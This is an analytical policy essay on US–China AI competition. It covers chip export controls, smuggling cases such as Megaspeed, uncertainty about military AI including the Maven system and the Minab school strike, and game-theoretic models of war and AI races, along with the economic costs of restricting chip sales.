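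Chinese factories cannot fill the gap yet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but each is much weaker than Nvidia's best. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites IFP estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, and the United States 6.89 million. Counting only Huawei somewhat understates China's total, but other Chinese manufacturers would have to be enormous to bring it close to the American figure.

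*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the production capacity of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecasts that it will fall to 2.2% in 2027. The paper also casts doubt on whether export controls can preserve a gap for long, because they have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the past. Both judgements could be right, since the forecast covers only two years and a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking tools might take ten.

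The restrictions on tools and memory probably do more to limit China's compute than those on finished chips, because a chipmaking machine adds to that compute every year, not just once as a purchased chip does.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of these. The range is wide because the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

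Customs records provide similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by differences in how countries classify goods, though such differences can cause discrepancies.

Smugglers usually evade the controls by inventing a customer. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), the indictment alleges that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false papers about who would use them. In this and similar cases, investigators worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had shipped.

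Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is the most prominent suspect in the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. It buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, and its largest customer is Alibaba, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary nevertheless received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

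A press investigation in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and Nvidia said its own review found no sign of diversion. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that they announced no charges. The departments said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

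The case also shows why BIS wanted a rule on renting chips. Alibaba would have got the same computing power whether Megaspeed let it use chips in a Malaysian data centre, which BIS's earlier guidance suggested was legal, or moved those chips to China, which would have been a crime.

Renting could become a larger source of computing power for China than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about nine million were available for commercial rent. That is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. Chinese customers rent only part of this capacity, but they could rent more if they were willing to pay and the rules allowed it.

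Chips smuggled past the controls increase China's compute by half, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. But smugglers would have to bring in more every year to have the same effect, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, also according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips also cost more, and their owners can't easily get Nvidia to repair them.

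### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese models

The evidence that export controls have held back Chinese models is much weaker. Chinese developers' lag behind the American frontier has not clearly grown, even though American companies have pulled further ahead in compute. If chip shortages were steadily holding Chinese developers back, that lag should have grown.

Chinese developers' steady lag fits two explanations. Compute may matter less than the controls' designers expected, and Chinese developers may have made up for scarce chips with distillation and more efficient methods. Or the controls may have kept the lag from disappearing, since chips are what Chinese companies most obviously lack.

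The apparent widening of the lag this autumn does not show how important rented chips are. Tom's Hardware partly attributed it to tighter rules on renting, but the new rule had been in force for only days, and existing customers have until February. A better test will come in the second half of 2027, after Chinese developers have trained a generation of models under the new rule. If BIS refuses most licences and the lag stays at six to nine months, rented chips were probably not very important.

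Compute also determines how many people can use a model at once. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips might match the rival's best model but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many AI agents on its own research. Benchmark scores don't measure this capacity, so the controls may have had a larger effect than the lag suggests.

### Whether they hinder the Chinese military

The controls are officially meant to slow China's military modernization. When prosecutors announced a smuggling case in December 2025, a US attorney called advanced AI chips "integral to modern military applications", according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. The chips are integral to only some military applications.

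A drone that recognises tanks needs one small chip, which China can make. Software that sorts satellite images or assigns interceptors to incoming missiles needs more computing power, but far less than a company needs to train a frontier model. The PLA can also download open-weight models that civilian companies have trained, so it needs only enough computing power to run them.

China could easily supply chips for even a large military data centre. One with 20,000 H100-equivalents would use about 1% of China's compute, or 3% of the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's middle estimate. In a shortage, the government could supply the military before civilian companies if it considered the work vital. The H200 rule bars military users, but this has little effect because the PLA could use smuggled or Huawei chips and leave the licensed ones to civilian companies.

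Controls might still hurt the PLA, because some military work needs enormous amounts of computing, such as simulating weapons or running thousands of hacking agents at once. China's military has sought large computers before. According to BIS, the American company Cadence admitted in July 2025 that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed chip-design technology to organisations that build supercomputers for military purposes.

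Export controls could also slow the PLA indirectly. If scarce chips keep Chinese companies' best models six months behind, the PLA's general-purpose AI will probably be at least six months behind too. That delay could matter a good deal in cyber operations, but much less for drones and targeting, which depend more on sensors, data and training.

Present evidence suggests that the controls restrain China's AI industry more than they restrain its armed forces. Public estimates of Chinese compute do not separate out the PLA's share, so a hidden military shortage is possible. But the burden of proof should be on those who claim there is one, because Beijing decides who gets the chips and can put the military first.

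### Chips that China will not buy

For most of 2026, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. In January, the same week that the United States moved to allow the sales, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. By May, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

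Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products in the quarter that ended in October, which would be roughly 90,000 chips at the January price, but then stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so Beijing was keeping out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in over several years.

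Chinese officials have given no public explanation. They may want to protect Huawei's sales or keep something to bargain with. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that they worry about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips pass through the United States before delivery. If so, testing the chips there to reassure Washington has made Beijing more suspicious.

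### Do controls make China more self-sufficient?

Critics say the controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought from Nvidia because its chips were better, and Huawei had trouble finding customers. The controls took away the better product and gave Huawei a protected market. Some American officials came to accept a version of this argument. According to *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, from Tom's Hardware, they seem to have approved exports of the H200 to China partly in the hope that Chinese companies would keep depending on Nvidia.

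Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 made domestic chips a priority, years before the first AI chip controls. On this view, selling H200s would give China more compute now without changing its plans.

Both the defenders and the critics can explain Beijing's refusal to admit the H200. It seems to support the defenders strongly, since China turned down the better product when it could have had it. But by 2026 Chinese officials had also watched Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within a year, and any sensible buyer would then look for a supplier that could not be cut off so easily. The refusal shows that China now wants to be self-sufficient, but it doesn't show when or why China came to want this so badly.

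To separate the two claims, researchers could compare AI chips with chips that the United States never restricted, such as the older types in cars and household appliances. If Chinese manufacturers gained ground equally quickly in both after 2022, general industrial policy is the better explanation. If they gained ground much faster in AI chips, the controls probably made a difference. Researchers could also check whether Chinese spending on chip design and equipment jumped above its earlier trend after October 2022. They would have to allow for the American sanctions on Huawei, which began in 2019 and may also have increased spending.

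Chinese companies had two million H200s on order in January, which suggests that private buyers still preferred Nvidia and that the push for Chinese chips came from the state. If Beijing lifted its restrictions and the companies kept buying from Huawei, that would mean the export controls had created a competitor that no longer needed protection.

The two claims are compatible. The controls probably sped up a policy that already existed, though my reading of the record is not enough for a firm answer.

 

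Controls on finished chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on tools and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. Fear of Chinese self-sufficiency is therefore a reason to sell China more chips, but not the machines to make them. The Trump administration's January 2026 policy roughly followed this logic by opening the way for H200 sales while leaving the restrictions on chipmaking tools in place.

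## How each option changes uncertainty about military AI

Washington cannot tell how much of China's compute the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses, and it lacks other information too. If the PLA had a swarm of drones for attacking ships, an American admiral would want to know whether the software could find a destroyer in bad weather and how often it would target a fishing boat by mistake. The admiral would also want to know how many units had the drones, and whether their officers would let them attack without human approval.

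A state can therefore be unsure what a rival's military AI can do, how reliably it works, how widely the rival has deployed it, and how the rival intends to use it. Resolving one of these doubts may not reduce the others. If a spy stole the swarm's software, American engineers could measure its accuracy, but they still would not know what orders its operators had.

There is little public evidence on Chinese military AI, and most of it concerns the first doubt. The procurement requests that CSET studied show what the PLA wanted to buy. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported in July that Chinese researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. That suggests what the researchers were attempting and where they got some of their help, but not what any unit has fielded.

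Outsiders know more about the American side. The software company Palantir supplies the main system, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The contract is worth $1.3 billion, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, sorts possible targets and recommends weapons for them. The United States used it in a war this year, while the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

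### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Long-range missiles are large and need a silo, a submarine or a heavy truck, and other countries can watch their test flights. Even so, the Cold War superpowers sometimes badly misjudged how many the other side had. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that by 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the actual Soviet count, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

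An accurate count of missiles stays useful for a while because missiles take time to build, but an army can copy a program onto 400 drones in an afternoon. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update can change both overnight. Developers can also do much of their testing in simulation, which satellites can't observe.

Compute is the nearest AI equivalent of a missile count, but it is a poor measure of military capability because a data centre with 20,000 chips might be running an excellent targeting model or a bad one.

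A state may also misjudge its own systems. Software that does well on test images can fail in dust or smoke, or against enemy tricks that nobody sees until the fighting starts. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

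The people who use a system may misunderstand it too. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites unnamed officials who said some American staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. Palantir says finding such problems is not its responsibility. Two people who knew the contracts said military users often come to believe a tool does something its contract does not promise. If these accounts are right, some American staff misunderstood their own software, and no agreement to share information with China would have corrected the mistake.

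### How doubt can lead to war

War is expensive, so two states that could both foresee its result would do better to accept that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why states often fight anyway, one of which is that each side has secrets about its own strength and good reasons to lie about them.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. The winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If both think A has a 0.5 chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting.

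Now suppose A has new software for shooting down missiles. A would have a 0.7 chance of winning if the software works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. A has tested it and is sure it works. B has seen no tests and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it works, so B puts A's chance of winning at 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. A expects 60 from a war and demands at least that much. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it offers A at most 50, and no split satisfies both.

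| A's chance of winning, as each side sees it | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Splits that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 | 40 | 60 | A gets 40 to 60 |
| A says 0.7, B says 0.4 | 60 | 50 | None |
| Both say 0.7 | 60 | 80 | A gets 60 to 80 |
| A says 0.4, B says 0.6 | 30 | 70 | A gets 30 to 70 |

With these costs, no deal is possible once A's estimate is more than 0.2 above B's. If A could prove that its software works, both would estimate 0.7 and they could settle. But A would say the software works even if it didn't, so B has no reason to believe an announcement alone. To prove it, A would have to show B how the software identifies missiles, and B could then build missiles that evade it. The problem is worse for hacking tools, because a target that learns which flaw a tool exploits can fix it.

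Fearon's example of such a disagreement is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed a Japanese minister who told them about the improvement.

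The argument applies less well to an all-out war between nuclear powers. If war did 60 in damage to each side, both could be certain of winning and still prefer a deal that gave A between 40 and 60. Rational leaders who expected to lose their cities would therefore need much more than a disagreement about software to start fighting. The danger is greater in a clash that both sides expect to keep small, such as one between drones at sea, because they expect little damage and a modest disagreement is enough to start it.

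Fearon also holds that two fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. But with few past wars to go by, an American general and a Chinese general could study identical test results and still disagree about how an AI system would perform in a real war, and sharing secrets would not settle that disagreement.

The fourth doubt, about what a rival means to do, can cause a war even when both sides agree on their relative strength. Suppose both put A's chance of winning a war at 0.5, and A can seize part of the prize before B responds. A doesn't know whether war would do 10 or 30 units of harm to B. B would fight if A took more than 60 in the first case, or more than 80 in the second. If A thinks the second case has a 60% chance of being true, taking 80 is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 to A, where 40 is its expected payoff from war. That is more than the 60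 it could safely take, so A takes 80 and runs a 40% risk of war.

Asking B would not help, because B benefits from sounding willing to fight whether or not it is. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" before Russia had openly warned Germany over Serbia. Fearon argues that a signal persuades only if sending it has a downside for the sender, as mobilizing an army does, and some of those signals make war more likely.

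### When knowing more is dangerous

Doubt can also prevent war. In the last row of the table above, each side thinks the other is probably stronger, and the range of possible deals is twice as wide as when both estimates are 0.5. A government that is unsure whether its AI could find every enemy submarine has a good reason not to try a first strike.

But fear of a stronger rival can speed up an arms race even while it discourages war. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way. Instead, the Americans built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

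Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made the strongest claim for ignorance. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. With two teams it works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins.
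3. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works properly. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the danger depends on how close those capabilities are. The trailing team can overtake by cutting safety, so the leader cuts its own safety until the trailing team no longer gains by trying. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead does not need to cut safety at all.

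If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and is careful, while a weak team takes more risks. Those risks usually lead to disaster only when both teams are weak, because otherwise the careful team wins. Two strong teams that are nearly equal in capability are fairly safe as long as neither knows how close they are, but they cut corners if they find out.

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, neither can tell whether a little less safety would decide the race, and they are safest of all. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

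| Setting | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, learning about the rival raises the danger from 33% to 42%. In the second, where the teams are less bothered by losing and risk-taking matters more than skill, it lowers the danger from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, which means their model does not support secrecy in every case.

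Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues studied the limit as m goes to infinity, where the leader is certain to win.

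Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, because a small gain in speed then gives little advantage. The effect is strongest when teams can see that they are close, since that is when they would otherwise cut the most corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, open information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. They still find that teams are never worse off for not knowing anyone's capability, including their own, but a government with a research budget cannot choose to know so little.

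The historical cases fit the theory, though they were chosen as illustrations. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But a failed satellite launch is not a global disaster, so the space race provides little evidence about whether states will gamble when failure would be one.

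The effect of openness on the United States and China depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is right, m is high, and it would be dangerous for the two governments to discover that they were nearly level. Anyone who expects AI to bring gradual advantages has reason to welcome more openness. For frontier models, the two countries are already close to the open case, because companies publish their results and government bodies such as CAISI test the other side's models. Most of the remaining secrets concern military systems and unreleased models.

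Both models also assume that the competitors have no agreement, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes an agreement harder to sustain. The two findings are compatible because knowing that a rival is close can tempt a state to race when it is free to do so, but reassures it when both states have promised not to.

### What outsiders could learn from the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, calls the extent of the American command's reliance on AI unprecedented. The attack gave Chinese analysts a rare chance to observe American military AI in use.

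They could learn something about how much AI speeds up military operations. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), confirmed that his forces were using AI and said it could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a Centcom fact sheet listing more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, and press reports of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. It also quotes the general in charge of Air Force special operations as saying AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

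Commanders are making these claims about their own success, but the number of strikes is hard to fake because the other side can count many of the explosions. An outsider can't work out how much of the speed came from AI, since the United States also had a large air force, an ally and time to plan. An analyst in Beijing would need to know how many targets the same staff could have struck without Maven, and there is no such comparison from the war.

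Speed is also weak evidence of who would win. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. Axios, which O'Connor cites, reported that Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. A Chinese planner could conclude from these facts either that American AI is formidable or that it doesn't win wars.

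Outsiders have to rely on the press for information about deployment. Cooper did not identify any of the systems. News reports named Maven and said that Anthropic's Claude was being used inside it. The article for The Washington Institute, by a serving Air Force officer, adds a third system, Anduril's Lattice, citing an opinion article in The Hill. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, from the Sichuan news site 川观新闻, says that large AI models were used throughout an entire combat system for the first time in history, but the public record does not establish this.

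Reliability is the hardest to judge, as the worst known error of the war shows. On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

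Everything public about AI's part in the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials and other anonymous sources. The Los Angeles Times reported that a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard base, although satellite pictures had shown walls and a playground for years. One analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the database. The order for an overwhelming first day left little time for checks, and Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that none of this reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. Former officers blamed people rather than software for the outdated data.

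An analyst in Beijing therefore cannot tell whether Maven made a mistake, passed on someone else's, or did what its contract required. The analyst also cannot work out an error rate without knowing how many of the 13,000 strikes went wrong. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, so a weakness that China spotted in February may no longer exist.

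The Americans may not know the error rate either. According to the officials, Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't check the results of its operations cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

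The war also shows how little outsiders can learn from an official promise about how a state uses AI. Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That may be true of every strike, but Feldstein said officers had very little time to review each target. Nobody outside the command can tell whether they were making decisions or approving a list. American conduct towards Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, is also weak evidence of how the United States would use AI against China.

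China's public response shows little of what its generals learned about AI. A PLA media centre posted "five lessons" from the war, on matters such as superior firepower, self-reliance and the enemy within, but none mentions AI as listed in The Cipher Brief's *China's Military*. A former CIA official told the outlet that Beijing usually keeps such views private. In *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say* (Lendon, Zhuang and Chang, 2026), a retired Chinese air force colonel worried mainly about defence, because Iran had got cheap drones and missiles past American systems. Other experts warned that China might misread its own strengths, the mistake that Fearon's example of overconfidence depends on.

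### The options compared

| Doubt | Full competition | Partial cooperation | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival's systems can do | Grows, because both sides release and publish less | Shrinks a little if they compare tests of civilian models | Shrinks for large models, because inspectors can check training runs, but not for small ones |
| How reliably they work | Grows, because both hide failures and hurry their own tests | Shrinks a little if they report accidents honestly | Shrinks a little, because inspectors see chips and not battles |
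| How widely the rival has deployed them | Grows, because both hide their units and suppliers | Could go either way: licences name buyers, but some activity moves to chips that need no licence | Shrinks for data centres, but not for drones and other weapons |
| How the rival means to use them | Grows, because each plans for the worst | Shrinks a little, because promises cost little | Shrinks most, because a state that accepts inspection gives something up |

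Full competition makes all four doubts worse because each side protects itself by hiding what it has, and its rival then assumes there is more than it can see. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make its rival feel less safe. Current openness could disappear quickly. CAISI was able to measure GLM-5.2 in the summer because a Chinese company had published it. If Beijing barred companies from releasing their best models, as its Commerce Ministry has discussed, American estimates of Chinese ability would depend much more on spying.

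A race would also leave each state less sure of its own systems, because there would be less time to test them. In Fearon's terms, the dangerous case is a general who trusts software that doesn't work. If A's missile defences don't work, its true chance of winning is 0.3 and a fair settlement would give it 20 to 40, but A will still demand 60. Perfect espionage by B would make this worse, because B would know that A was wrong and offer even less.

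The argument that ignorance is safer only weakly supports full competition. Neither government is ignorant of its own capability, and a race makes each suspect that the other is ahead or close behind, the kind of suspicion that was enough to lead the United States to build 1,000 missiles during the Cold War.

Partial cooperation affects uncertainty about military AI through both its narrow agreements and its export controls. The agreements could reduce doubts about reliability, for example if each side told the other when a system had malfunctioned near its border. But each side would withhold information that exposed a weakness, such as which camouflage defeats its drones, because the other could exploit it.

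Selective export controls let Washington gather information as well as deny China chips. Under the H200 rule, sellers have to identify buyers and certify that no military user will get the chips. Washington learns only about compute that the PLA is not using if the certificates are true, and is misled if they are false. Beijing learns nothing about American forces either way, so licensing can reduce uncertainty only for Washington.

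The controls also make China's AI activity harder for the United States to track. When Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market, its sales records would have given a fair picture of the country's AI compute. American records don't list the customers of Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips would fill about 65 military data centres of 20,000 chips each.

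Washington might still prefer that China have a smaller, less visible supply of chips than a larger one it could see. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to limit what China can do, but worse if the main worry is a war through miscalculation, because a wrong guess about a hidden force can do as much harm as the force itself. Washington also could not recover its old visibility just by selling more chips, because Beijing now keeps most of them out.

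Under full cooperation, inspectors could count chips and confirm that nobody had trained a forbidden model. This would remove most of the uncertainty about large training runs, which matters most to people who fear a sudden leap in AI. It would do much less to reduce uncertainty about how well a particular weapon works, such as a drone swarm. Inspectors counting chips couldn't tell whether the swarm's software found 60% of its targets or 95%, and the drones would be in a warehouse that the treaty did not cover.

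Inspection would reduce doubt about intentions by more than its technical findings alone would. It exposes secrets and slows projects, so a government that planned to race or attack would be less willing to accept it. Accepting it is therefore what Fearon calls a costly signal, and unlike mobilizing an army, it doesn't bring the two sides closer to war. By comparison, the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in military decisions required each leader to give up very little. It may be sincere, but neither government can check the other's compliance, and a state that intended to break the agreement would have signed it too.

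The knowledge that inspectors provide becomes dangerous if the treaty collapses. Each government would then know almost exactly how close the other was, with no treaty to stop it from racing. Armstrong and colleagues found that when losing seems as bad as disaster, the danger is greatest if each side knows the other's progress. A treaty that let China catch up with the United States would also make a near tie more likely.

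## What each option costs the two economies

Each option has economic costs, and people disagree about their size partly because they count different losses. When Washington blocks Nvidia from selling a chip to China, Nvidia loses a sale. The United States loses less than that if another buyer takes the chip, and the world loses nothing if that buyer has as much use for it as the Chinese buyer did.

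### Losses and transfers

The American charge on H200 sales is mostly a transfer, which moves money from one party to another, rather than a real loss, which reduces the total. Under a deal announced in December 2025, Nvidia could sell the chips to Chinese customers if it gave the US government 25% of the revenue, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* (2026). The government collects the money as an import tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

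Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that margin, an H200 sold for $27,000 would cost about $6,800 to make and earn Nvidia about $20,200. A 25% tariff on that price would be $6,750.

| What happens to the chip | Nvidia earns | US government earns | Both together |
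|---|---|---|---|
| China buys it, no tariff | $20,200 | $0 | $20,200 |
| China buys it, Nvidia absorbs the tariff | $13,450 | $6,750 | $20,200 |
| China buys it and pays the tariff on top | $20,200 | $6,750 | $26,950 |
| Another customer buys it at the same price | $20,200 | $0 | $20,200 |
| Nvidia never makes it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The tariff causes a real loss only if it prevents a sale. The sums have also been small so far. Licensed sales to China in that quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and the government's share was at most about $600 million.

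### What past controls cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American companies when the US government put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Two of the four researchers work for the Federal Reserve and two for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, neither of which sells chips.

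They first looked at share prices in the days around 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. Relative to the wider market, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% within 20 days, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

They then compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. Over the following three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to those companies. The suppliers did not significantly cut capital spending. They also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those companies would pass the goods on. The suppliers found no extra customers at home or in friendly countries to replace those they lost.

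The Chinese companies on the lists coped better. They signed up new Chinese suppliers, and the revenue of their existing suppliers outside the United States rose. Part of the American loss therefore went to foreign competitors.

Share prices reflect all the profits that investors expect in future, so the $130 billion is not an annual cost, and adding it to a year's lost sales would be a mistake. The study period ends just as the first controls on AI chips began, so most of the evidence concerns customers in telecoms, transport and electronics. It is still better evidence than a forecast, because the researchers measured what happened to companies.

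### Estimates for a closed Chinese market

Full competition could close the Chinese market to American chipmakers altogether. ITIF, a think tank that wants Washington to keep chip controls to a minimum, estimates in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that this would cost them about $77 billion in sales, nearly a quarter of their revenue. The estimate is based on 2024, when China bought 24% of the $631 billion in chips sold worldwide and American companies supplied 50.7% of what China bought.

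ITIF estimated the lost R&D spending by multiplying the lost sales by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chipmakers spent on R&D in 2024.

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost sales a year | Lost research a year | Chip jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | Over 8,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | About 20,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | Over 40,000 |
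| 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | Over 80,000 |

The last row includes chips for phones, cars and washing machines, many of which the two countries could keep trading while competing in AI. The row is therefore closer to economic decoupling in chips than to full competition as defined here.

ITIF also assumed that foreign companies would pick up every lost American sale, so worldwide chip sales would not change. South Korean firms would gain $20.6 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9.1 billion. The loss to the world would come from Chinese buyers ending up with worse or more expensive chips, which ITIF did not try to measure.

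Older estimates of the losses from a total ban are similar or larger. In 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Semiconductors Fact Sheet* put the loss at $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs. The consultancy BCG predicted in 2020 that American chipmakers would lose 37% of their revenue. These two estimates and ITIF's are not independent, because the Chamber's sheet cites BCG, and ITIF used market shares from a report that BCG wrote with the Semiconductor Industry Association. The association and the Chamber both represent companies that want to sell to China. That is a reason to examine the estimates' assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

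The most important assumption is that a chipmaker that loses Chinese sales cannot sell the chips to anyone else. If a company spends 17.7% of its revenue on research, losing $10 billion of Chinese sales with no other buyers cuts its research budget by $1.77 billion. If it sells 80% of those chips elsewhere at the same price, it loses only $2 billion of revenue, and its research budget falls by about $350 million.

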